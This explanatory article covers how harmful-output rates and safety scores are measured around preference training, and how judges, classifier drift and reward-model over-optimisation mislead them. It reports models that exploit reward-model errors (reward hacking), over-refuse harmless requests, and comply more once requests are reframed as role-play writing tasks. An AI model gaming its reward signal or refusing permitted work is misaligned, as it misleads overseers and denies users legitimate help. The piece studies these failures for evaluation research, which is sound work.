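# Measuring harmful-output rates before and after preference training, and how self-labelled safety scores can mislead

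## What a harmful-output rate measures and who supplies the labels

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A model trained only on existing text will often comply when someone asks for help with a robbery or tries to elicit abusive text. Developers therefore use preference training, which trains the model further on judgments of which of two or more responses is better. They often report afterwards how much rarer harmful responses have become, usually with a harmful-output rate. This is the share of the model's responses to a stated set of prompts, under stated sampling settings, that meet a stated definition of harmful.

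### How preference training works

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic ran the procedure. Paid online workers typed messages to a model and chose between two sampled responses at each turn. For helpfulness, they chose the better response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and chose the *more harmful* response, which training then treated as the worse of the pair. The first dataset held about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic left the meaning of "harmful" largely to the workers' intuitions, and its own researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

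The comparisons then train a reward model, which is usually a language model with its last layer changed so that it outputs a single number. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for such models, gives the standard formula. If the reward model scores response A at R(A) and response B at R(B), the predicted probability that people prefer A is

1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))).

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them.

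In the next step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a small penalty for drifting far from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that developers can skip both the separate reward model and reinforcement learning by training the language model directly on the preference pairs with a simple loss.

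Developers often repeat the cycle. A reward model becomes less reliable at high scores because its training data includes few comparisons between very good responses. Anthropic therefore had workers compare responses from its improved models, and retrained on the new comparisons roughly every week for about five weeks. Those rounds added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons but no harmlessness comparisons, so the harm labels used for the final models applied to responses from earlier models.

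### The definition, and the choices inside it

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formal account of attack success rates, which are harmful-output rates on prompts that someone wrote or altered to provoke harmful answers. Their account carries over to the general case. Draw a prompt x from a distribution of prompts. The model, under fixed settings such as temperature and maximum length, produces a response y. An ideal criterion s equals 1 if y really meets the definition of harmful and 0 if it does not. A judge J, which may be a person, a trained classifier or a prompted language model, also returns 1 or 0. This gives two rates:

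r = Pr[s(x, y) = 1], the true rate;

p = Pr[J(x, y) = 1], the rate that the judge reports.

A published percentage is an estimate of p from a finite sample. If the judge marks 20 responses in 1,000 as harmful, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points. Using more prompts reduces that error but not the difference between p and r.

The choice of prompts alone can change a harmful-output rate several-fold. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on direct harmful requests and common jailbreak templates (stock wordings meant to get round a refusal), and found unsafe rates between 2% and 33%. When they rewrote the direct single-turn requests as elaborate writing tasks, with a role to play or a tone to keep, every model's rate rose by a factor of 1.9 to 8.4, and eight of the eleven exceeded 40%. Harmless prompts in a test set can also inflate the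 rate, because helpful answers to them count against the model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one published set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer helpfully without breaking any reasonable policy.

Sampling settings matter in a less obvious way. Under greedy decoding the model always takes the most probable next piece of text. Under random sampling it draws from the probabilities, and a higher temperature gives unlikely pieces more of a chance. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through several small models with five random seeds at each temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, the label changed between seeds on 5.1% of prompts under greedy decoding and on 23.6% at temperature 1.0. (Greedy decoding ought to give no changes at all. Larsen puts the remainder down to rounding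 differences in the hardware and to inconsistency in the judge.)

Unstable labels need not shift the average. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled two Llama 2 chat models 49 times per prompt under each of 49 settings, the share of single responses marked harmful stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of *prompts* with at least one harmful response in 49 climbed with temperature. Counting by response and counting by prompt are different measurements, and the arithmetic separates them quickly. If each response to a prompt has a 2% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten independent tries is

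1 − (1 − 0.02)^10 = 0.183, or 18.3%.

The 18.3% figure assumes that every prompt has the same 2% chance of drawing a harmful answer on each of ten tries. It is the highest rate that ten tries can produce when the average rate per response is 2%. If one prompt in fifty always draws a harmful answer and the others never do, the share of prompts that draw one stays at 2% however many times each is asked. The rate per response therefore does not determine how likely a persistent user is to get a harmful answer, and a developer who wants to know that has to sample each prompt repeatedly.

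The rate also depends on the severity threshold. Larsen's judge sorted responses into refusals, partial answers hedged with warnings, and full compliance. Across all settings, Llama 3.1 8B complied fully 5.9% of the time and partially 10.9% of the time, so its harmful-output rate is 5.9% if only full compliance counts and 16.8% if partial answers count too. Changing the judge also changes the rate. Larsen gave 35,005 responses from two models to two judges with the same rubric. A larger Llama model marked 1,955 as full compliance (5.6%), and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku marked 2,915 (8.3%). Comparing two published rates requires that all of these choices match, or a good argument that a mismatch doesn't affect the comparison.

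### Safety scores that are not rates

Developers also report progress with measures that do not count harmful answers, such as the mean score from a reward model or a cost model. A cost model is a reward model for harm, in which a higher score means a more harmful response. Suppose a cost model treats any score above zero as harmful. A model whose responses all score −1 has a mean of −1 and no harmful output. A model with 90% of its responses at −2 and 10% at +8 has the same mean, but 10% of its responses are harmful. Mean human ratings have a related weakness. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's raters scored responses to roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts on a five-point scale, where 3, 4 and 5 all meant "no safety violation" with increasing helpfulness. The mean can therefore rise even if the number of violations stays the same. Meta also reported the percentage of violations, which removes the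 ambiguity.

A pairwise win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. If the judge always prefers the harmless response when exactly one of the two is harmful, and otherwise chooses at random, the safer model's win rate is 50% plus half the difference between the two harmful-output rates. A fall in the harmful-output rate from 2% to zero gives a win rate of 51%, and so does a fall from 42% to 40%, so the win rate doesn't show how often either model produces harmful output. With real judges, the win rate is even less like a count of harmful outputs, because they choose between two harmless responses based on tone or detail.

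Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, put win rates on a scale where a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. Bai and colleagues give a conversion in which one unit of reward-model score equals about 174 Elo points. Win rates, Elo ratings and reward-model scores therefore all express the same relative quantity, at least while the reward model predicts human choices well. They can show that people prefer the new model's behaviour to the old one's, but measuring how often harm occurs requires counting harmful outputs.

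### What the judge's errors do to the count

Two numbers describe a judge. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that it marks harmful, and specificity is the share of truly harmless responses that it marks harmless. The reported rate is made up of harmful responses that the judge catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

p = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity).

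Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the same equation for judges that mark answers correct or incorrect, and notes that it also holds for win rates, with human preference in place of ground truth.

When the true harmful-output rate r is small, false alarms make up most of the reported rate. If the judge's specificity is 95%, a model that never produces anything harmful still gets a reported rate of 5%. With the same specificity and a sensitivity of 90%, a true fall from 2% to 0.5% appears as a fall from 6.7% to 5.4%, so a 75% reduction looks like a reduction of about 19%.

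The more awkward case is a judge whose errors differ between the old model and the new one. Preference training changes how a model writes as well as what it will help with, and a judge that handled the old style well may handle the new one badly. Some invented numbers:

| Case | True rate r | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rate p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 90% | 95% | 22.0% |
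| After: harm halves, judge as accurate as before | 10% | 90% | 95% | 13.5% |
| After: harm unchanged, judge misses more of it | 20% | 47.5% | 95% | 13.5% |

The reported rates do not distinguish the last two rows. Even a judge that is equally accurate on two systems can report a difference where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the reported rates are 0.46 and 0.60. (The identity implies a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on one system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the other.) They also collect signs that judges' errors differ between systems in practice. For instance, earlier researchers had noticed that two different judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. To correct for a judge's errors,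 an evaluator can first estimate them using human labels on a sample of each model's responses.

### Three kinds of self-labelling

A self-labelled safety score relies on a judge connected to what it measures. Its labels come from the source of the training signal, the model under test, or the developer's own unpublished labelling.

In Anthropic's early work, the reward model's score was both the reward in training and a measure the researchers plotted to follow the model's progress. At an earlier stage of the project, the harmlessness score rose into the upper tail of the scores in the human comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. When workers later compared successive snapshots for helpfulness, the snapshots' Elo ratings did not match the reward model's predictions. Training strengthens whatever the reward model overrates, so its errors on the trained model's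 responses are not a random sample of its errors and tend to make the score too high.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3 family, includes an example of labels supplied by a model under test. To measure how well the models could deceive people by email, Meta had Llama 3 70B and the larger Llama 3 405B write to a simulated victim. Llama 3 70B also played the victim and judged whether each attempt had succeeded. It marked 24% of its own attempts as successful and 14% of the larger model's. The smaller model may have been the better deceiver, but a judge that favours text like its own would produce the same ordering, and the two rates are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

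A model can also label its own training data. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model scores its own responses, trains on the resulting preferences, and repeats the process. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version in which a response's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model assigns to it. Under that rule, a harmful response outscores a harmless one if the model is more likely to give the harmful one. Both papers are about making models more capable in general, and the rule may serve that purpose, but as a measure of safety it would only show how likely the model already is to give each response.

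Labels that only the developer has seen may be good, but outsiders cannot estimate their sensitivity or specificity. Meta built internal safety benchmarks of over 4,000 prompts per capability or language, and reported that Llama 3 405B compared well with competing systems. It acknowledged that nobody outside the company could reproduce the numbers, and left the competitors unnamed for that reason.

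### Why over-refusal belongs beside the rate

A model that answers every prompt with "I can't answer that" has a harmful-output rate of zero under almost any definition of harm. A better judge would not change this, since the zero is correct. The rate does not measure over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests. Meta measures over-refusal for Llama 3 on borderline prompts, such as how to steal the spotlight from a friend, which sound risky but have a safe and helpful answer.

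Preference training pushes models towards unhelpful refusals unless something counteracts it. Bai and colleagues thought a flat refusal was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and much easier to learn than being helpful. Many of their earlier models came close to refusing this way, recommending therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. They partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

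Large differences of this kind may not show up in the harm rate alone. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), Llama-2-70B answered 64% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test set for over-refusal, after ordinary safety fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning examples also included a written reflection on whether the request was safe, the model answered 96%, with comparable results on the safety benchmarks. Refusing more also does not always make a model safer. Li and colleagues scored usefulness from 0 to 3 alongside harm. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had consistently low unsafe rates and usefulness mostly below 1.5, which they read as a possible sign of blanket refusal. Llama 3.1 8B was no more useful, averaging 1.43, but its unsafe rate averaged 41%.

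Over-refusal is measured with a separate judge, which also makes errors. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared three automatic judges with human labels on responses to harmless prompts, using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A judge built for this task scored 0.81, WildGuard, a widely used classifier, scored 0.60, and the judge that the same researchers used for harmful prompts scored 0.48. That last judge counted a response as compliant even if it refused first and then offered generic suggestions, which makes an over-refusing model look more helpful than it is.

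## Toxicity scores after detoxification: the 2021 DeepMind study

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of whether an automatic safety score still agrees with human ratings once developers have worked to lower it. The team at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, used several methods to make a language model less toxic and compared automatic scores with human ratings as the interventions grew stronger. The automatic scores came from Perspective API, a free service run by Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw trained it on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion.

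The study's lesson applies to preference training because the arrangement is similar. A classifier trained on human labels shapes what the model produces and then measures the improvement. The methods themselves were not preference training, since they involved no choices between pairs of responses and no reward model. Perspective was commonly used both to shape models and to evaluate them. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to help evaluate their models' output and to reduce harmful training data. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service, and found 29 that filtered training data with it and 61 that evaluated language models with it.

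### Three ways of lowering the score

The DeepMind model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on C4, a large collection of web text. For the first intervention, the researchers scored every document in C4 with Perspective, removed those above a threshold, and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, kept 22% of the documents.

The second intervention filtered the model's output. For each prompt, the system generated up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01 for toxicity, or the lowest-scoring one if none passed. Welbl and colleagues used this classifier so that Perspective would not do both the filtering and the measuring. It was only partly independent of Perspective, because they trained it on another set of labelled comments that Jigsaw researchers had published. The third intervention, PPLM ("plug-and-play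 language models"), adjusts the model's internal state as it generates text, steering it away from text that a small classifier labels toxic.

The study measured toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 benchmark of 100,000 opening fragments of web text. The model continued each fragment 25 times. The reported rate is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, rather than the share of all continuations that did.

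| Intervention | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| PPLM only | 76% | 25% | 5% |
| Strictest training filter only | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| Output filter only | 31% | 5% | 1% |
| Strictest training filter and output filter | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| All three | 8% | 1% | 0% |

The best combination scored about six times lower than the best earlier published result on toxic prompts, and 17 times lower on non-toxic ones. With no prompt, the score rounded to 0.00, which left no room for improvement on that measure. The researchers doubted that such small differences meant anything when an imperfect classifier assigned the labels, so they turned to human raters.

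### What the human raters found

The researchers prepared 300 continuations from each version of the model, and at least three people from a pool of 49 rated each one as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or unsure. A random sample from a detoxified model would have contained hardly any text with high toxicity scores, so the researchers over-sampled it, drawing 15% of the texts from the top quarter of the scale, and weighted the ratings to compensate. They dropped the "unsure" ratings and counted both toxic labels as 1 and "not toxic" as 0.

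The raters agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 across all the models (alpha uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa). The instructions didn't make clear whether sarcasm, neutral reports of a crime or quoted insults counted as toxic. The human ratings are therefore a noisy standard that no classifier could match perfectly.

As the interventions became stronger, the mean Perspective score and the mean human rating both fell, with few exceptions. The methods made the model less toxic, and the automatic score was enough to show the direction of the change.

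Welbl and colleagues found a different result for continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75. The mean Perspective score of these texts stayed around 0.85 for every version of the model, but their mean human rating dropped almost to zero under the strongest interventions, where most of what Perspective still marked as very likely toxic was harmless. The most extreme result rests on little data, because the model with all three interventions produced only three samples in the top band. But the pattern also appears with weaker interventions and grows with their strength.

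The study prints seven high-scoring texts from a model with both filters. They include a description of a Belgian-style ale (0.90) and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons (0.95). Five of the seven contain a word such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", whose first four letters spell an ethnic slur. That may have triggered the classifier, although the researchers do not explain these cases.

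### The cost to text about and by minority groups

Other false alarms involved the names of social groups. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest training filter. One researcher read 50 flagged continuations and judged about a third of them harmless, a third toxic and a third unclear.

A classifier that overrates the toxicity of text by or about certain groups also removes too much of that text from the training data. Welbl and colleagues measured the effect through loss, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The original model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well. After training-data filtering, loss rose for both, but more for sentences about female actors. It also rose more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans,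 and more for tweets in African-American English than for those in what the study calls White-Aligned English. Overall, the strictest filter made the model about as poor at predicting web text as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

This kind of damage can also be hard to see in the loss. Suppose an output filter rejects text about women in all but one of every 100 million attempts. The researchers proved that such a filter raises the loss per token (a word or piece of a word) by at most −ln(10^−8)/n, where n is the document's length in tokens. For a 100-token document the limit is 0.18, which is less than the 0.25 gap between the original model and the unfiltered one a third of its size. The loss would therefore look acceptable even though the filtered system would almost never write about women.

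The automatic Perspective scores also differed between dialects, but the human raters found no such difference. The model trained with the strictest filter produced at least one high-scoring continuation for 22% of prompts from tweets in African-American English, against 14% for White-Aligned English. The mean human ratings were 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, with standard errors about as large as the ratings. With only 100 texts per group, the human study could have missed a small difference, but its results don't support the difference in Perspective scores.

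### Why most flags become false alarms

Part of the disagreement over high-scoring texts follows from arithmetic, and would appear even if the judge had not become any less accurate. *Precision* is the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. In terms of the true rate r,

precision = (r × sensitivity) / (r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)).

The table applies this to the judge from the earlier examples, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

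| True rate r | Reported rate p | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 82% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 27% |
| 0.5% | 5.4% | 8% |

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, then as harmful responses become rarer, it makes fewer correct flags and slightly more false ones. Any training method that lowers the true rate of harmful responses therefore also lowers the judge's precision. Once the true rate drops below about 5.3%, most flags are false alarms.

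Jigsaw's scaling of its scores makes the effect easy to misread. Welbl and colleagues treated a score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. If a score of 0.85 means an 85% chance of toxicity in that dataset, such scores are about 5.7 times (0.85/0.15) as common among toxic texts as among harmless ones. Where only 2% of texts are toxic, the odds that a text with this score is toxic are 5.7 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.12, a probability of roughly 10%. This calculation assumes that the classifier works as well on model output as on the comments it was trained on, which is doubtful, but it shows how a mean score of 0.85 can occur alongside a human rating close to zero.

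Optimising against the classifier can also lower its sensitivity. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and that the judge in the table flags 180 of these and 40 of the 800 harmless ones. An intervention then replaces nine in ten of the flagged responses with harmless text that the judge does not flag, and changes nothing else. The judge now flags 22 responses, of which 18 are harmful, so its precision is still 82%, but the 20 harmful responses it originally missed all remain. The reported rate has fallen by 90%, from 22% to 2.2%, and the true rate by 81%, from 20% to 3.8%. The judge's sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 47% because the intervention removed only harmful responses that the judge had flagged.

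Rare harm thus leads to false alarms, and optimising against a judge leads to missed harm. Reading only the flagged responses would reveal the false alarms but not the missed harm. The DeepMind raters also saw low-scoring text, and their average toxicity ratings fell, so missed toxicity cannot have cancelled out the improvement.

The study's correlations between human ratings and classifier scores do not show how much optimisation contributed. With the strictest training filter, which used Perspective, Perspective's correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.49 to 0.30, while the separate classifier's fell only from 0.59 to 0.54. This would be expected if filtering with a classifier makes its scores less informative. But with the output filter, which used the separate classifier, that classifier's correlation rose slightly, to 0.62, and Perspective's fell to 0.35. Detecting over-optimisation,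 in which a score keeps rising after the quality it stands for has stopped improving, requires an experiment that varies how hard the model trains against the classifier.

### When the judge changes between measurements

These comparisons assume that the same classifier scored the model before and after the intervention. Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly, gave users no way to call an earlier version, and warned that it could not announce every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) tested how much this mattered by resubmitting old text to the service.

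The prompts in RealToxicityPrompts were first scored before September 2020. When they were rescored in February 2023, 11,676 scored above 0.5, down from 21,744. The paper describes this as a 49% reduction, but its counts give 46%. Many of the new scores look more accurate. A sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, went from 0.87 to 0.01, and a question about developing an "IoT product" went from 0.78 to 0.02. Even so, a comparison is unreliable if only one side of it is scored with the improved version.

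Published comparisons of detoxification methods combined scores from different versions of Perspective. The paper on UDDIA, one such method, copied the scores of competing methods from earlier work. It reported an average worst-case toxicity of 33.2% for UDDIA, which is the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the same continuations, with the paper only a few months old, the figure was 23.6%, or 29% lower. Re-scoring also made UDDIA more toxic relative to the other methods and a method called DAPT less toxic, so no single correction factor would repair such a comparison.

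Rankings changed as well. By April 2023, HELM, a Stanford benchmark that adds models over time, had been running for about six months and had toxicity results for 37 models. Re-scoring their stored outputs that month changed the share of toxic responses for 13 models and the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place.

Keeping the old prompt labels while scoring new continuations, which Pozzobon and colleagues identify as standard practice, caused another error. It made models look less toxic than they did when both prompts and continuations were rescored, especially on toxic prompts. A likely reason is that the old "toxic" group included thousands of prompts like the football sentence, which rarely lead to toxic continuations.

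The same problem may affect DeepMind's sixfold and 17-fold reductions, since Welbl and colleagues took the earlier results from the 2020 benchmark paper instead of scoring those outputs again. Those results also came from a different base model, GPT-2. The comparisons with DeepMind's own unfiltered model are more reliable. To prevent the problem, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing model outputs with the date of scoring, and re-scoring old outputs whenever a new method is added to the comparison. Maintainers of a running benchmark can score a fixed set of control texts each time they add a model, and re-score every model if the control results change.

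### What has replaced Perspective

Jigsaw announced in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that Perspective's last day will be 31 December 2026 and that it will not directly help users move to another tool. After that date, nobody will be able to re-score old outputs with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a fixed reference for historical comparisons.

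In 2021 the concern was that a model might continue a fragment of web text with abuse. Developers of assistants now also need to know whether a model will help with a harmful request. Toxicity scores are a poor guide to that, because harmful instructions, such as those for a robbery, can be politely worded. Evaluators have moved to prompted language models and to guard models, which are classifiers built to check the inputs and outputs of other models. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two guard models with downloadable weights, take a written policy as part of their input, so the evaluator can specify what counts as harmful. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a public safety benchmark with numbered versions.

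Downloadable weights remove one cause of drift, because an evaluator can run the exact same model years later. Hartmann and colleagues warn that the written policy can still drift, since few people record versions of their prompts. With OpenAI's free moderation service, the model itself can change, because users call a "latest" model that the company can replace without changing the name.

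## Anthropic's separate training and test reward models

Bai and colleagues followed one model as preference training pushed it steadily harder against a single score, which the DeepMind study did not do. They split their comparison data in half and trained a reward model on each half. One, the training reward model, supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, and the other, the test reward model, only scored the results. Both scores should rise together if training made the responses better, but the training reward model's score should rise above the other if training exploited errors peculiar to that model.

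The researchers trained two sets of language models in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained every model in one set against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and each model in the other set against a reward model of its own size. Test reward models of all seven sizes then scored every language model.

The training and test reward models gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the training reward model gave the higher mean score. Larger reward models were more robust, and language models trained against small ones ended up with poor scores from the largest test reward model. Small reward models were also less useful for testing, because their scores distinguished less clearly between better and worse language models.

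These are mean scores, not harmful-output rates. Bai and colleagues also warned that the experiment was inconclusive because both reward models might fail in the same way. How much a shared failure would matter depends on how selection inflates a score.

### Why selecting for a score inflates it

Write a response's score as S = Q + e, where Q is its true quality and e is the reward model's error, both measured from their averages. If Q and e are independent and normally distributed, then among responses with score s,

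average Q = s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(e)).

When quality and error have equal variance, the true gain is on average half the measured gain, because a response can score high either by being good or by being overrated. This happens even if the reward model is unbiased, with errors that average zero over all responses. Selection favors overrated responses, so the errors among the selected responses average above zero.

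In best-of-n, the simplest kind of selection, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Suppose each score is the sum of quality and error, which each have a variance of 1. The best of 100 responses then scores about 3.5 above the average, but its quality is only about 1.8 above. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring responses more likely. The same arithmetic applies to labels written by an AI model and to a cost model, where selection favours responses whose harm the model underestimates.

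A test reward model with entirely independent errors would remove the inflation. Its errors would not have influenced which responses were chosen, so they would still average zero on those responses, and its score would rise by the true 1.8.

### Errors that both reward models share

Reward models that learn from the same workers will share some errors. If the workers tend to miss subtle falsehoods, both models will learn to overrate fluent but inaccurate answers. Bai and colleagues found something like this when they wrote a pair of replies by hand, one admitting ignorance and the other giving a subtly inaccurate account of US presidential elections. Their reward models strongly favoured the inaccurate one.

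To include such errors in the calculation, split each reward model's error into a part that both models share and a private part. Let quality have a variance of 1, the shared error 0.5 and each private error 0.5. The training score then has a variance of 2. When selection raises it by 4, each component contributes in proportion to its variance:

| Component | Variance | Rise in training score | Rise in test score | Rise in quality |
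|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shared error | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Training model's private error | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The test score reveals only one of the two units of inflation, so in this model the gap between the scores is a lower bound on how much the training score overstates the improvement.

The scores alone cannot show how much inflation remains. Suppose instead that quality has a variance of 1.5 and the reward models share no errors. The training score again rises by 4 and the test score by 3, but quality now also rises by 3. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that, for any number of judges, an evaluator cannot distinguish an error shared by all the judges from real quality without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions. They add that random noise in a single outside measure looks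 exactly like an error that all the judges share. They recommend using two outside measures that go wrong for different reasons, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

Reward models can share errors that come from their pretraining, as well as from the people who label the preference data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that both of Anthropic's reward models started from language models trained on the same text, so the split experiment may understate the problem. To test the effect of a shared starting point, they trained five versions of T5, a Google language model, from scratch with different random seeds. They turned each into five reward models, using the same preference data for all 25.

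The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, they averaged 69.2% accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But differences appeared when one reward model picked the best of several responses. Models that shared its original training run scored the chosen response higher than models from other runs did.

Eisenstein and colleagues also checked the trained models with two evaluators: a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data, and PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those data and was only instructed to choose the better response. During reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's judgements showed more over-optimisation, with win rates falling as the models moved away from their starting point. This is direct evidence that a held-out reward model can give too favourable a result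 when its labels come from the same source as the training labels.

Human comparisons avoid reward models' errors, though workers make errors of their own. In Anthropic's comparisons between snapshots of its later models, the reward model's predictions were too high, partly for a reason unrelated to exploitation. The predictions were based on single replies at the end of conversations written by other models, whereas the workers held whole conversations with the models under test. Scoring the workers' own conversations instead removed a substantial part of the gap, but not all of it. These were not the models from the split experiment, so the comparison cannot be used to determine the share of the inflation measured by the test reward model.

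### An artificial standard of quality

Tracking the growth of this inflation in detail would take a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score throughout.

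To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response that the new model writes, take the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under the new model than under the original. The average of these logarithms is the KL divergence, and it is zero when the two models are identical. For best-of-n selection it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the divergence and R as the gain in gold score, two curves fitted the results:

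best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α describes how quickly the gold score would rise without over-optimisation, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation bends the curve downwards. Their values depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The reinforcement learning formula for the gold score fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000.

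Larger proxies had smaller values of β, which agrees with Anthropic's finding that larger reward models are harder to exploit. More preference data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data size, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses that question. A larger language model gained less from training than a smaller one, but the difference between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

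The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the curve from reinforcement learning to methods that train directly on preference pairs, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The curve fitted the results from these methods well too.

The earlier arithmetic doesn't explain why these curves eventually fall. With normally distributed, independent errors, quality would keep rising by a fixed fraction of each gain in score, however strong the selection. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses moving outside the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

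Because the experiment treats the gold score as the truth, any error in the gold model counts as quality. The experiment can show where a proxy departs from its labels, but it can't reveal when those labels differ from what people want, as when labellers choose an answer that only appears correct. Its labels are also perfectly consistent, whereas annotators in real preference data typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023).

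### A repeat with newer models

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with small versions (1 to 2 billion parameters) of Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, open models from Alibaba and Meta. Their gold score was the average of two newer 8-billion-parameter reward models. As an outside check, they used two of Google's Gemma 4 models, which agreed with the gold score on about 86% of pairs.

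They calculated the share of each proxy's measured gain that did not appear in the gold score. In one run this share was 7% after 50 training steps and 39% after 600, because the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had levelled off. Across the four combinations of language model and proxy, the final share was between 41% and 66%.

They also asked each trained model 300 factual questions and questions about 300 things that do not exist, such as invented laws, novels and towns:

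| Language model | Proxy reward model | Gain not confirmed | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | – | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None (before training) | – | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

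Both proxies learned from the same pool of comparisons and had the same held-out accuracy, 79.8%. But models trained against the Qwen proxy invented details almost every time, while those trained against the Llama proxy mostly declined to answer, often explaining how to look the answer up instead. Neither proxy gave lower scores to factual errors. The Llama proxy's models look far better on questions about nonexistent things, but a developer who measured only those would miss that the models had also stopped answering ordinary questions.

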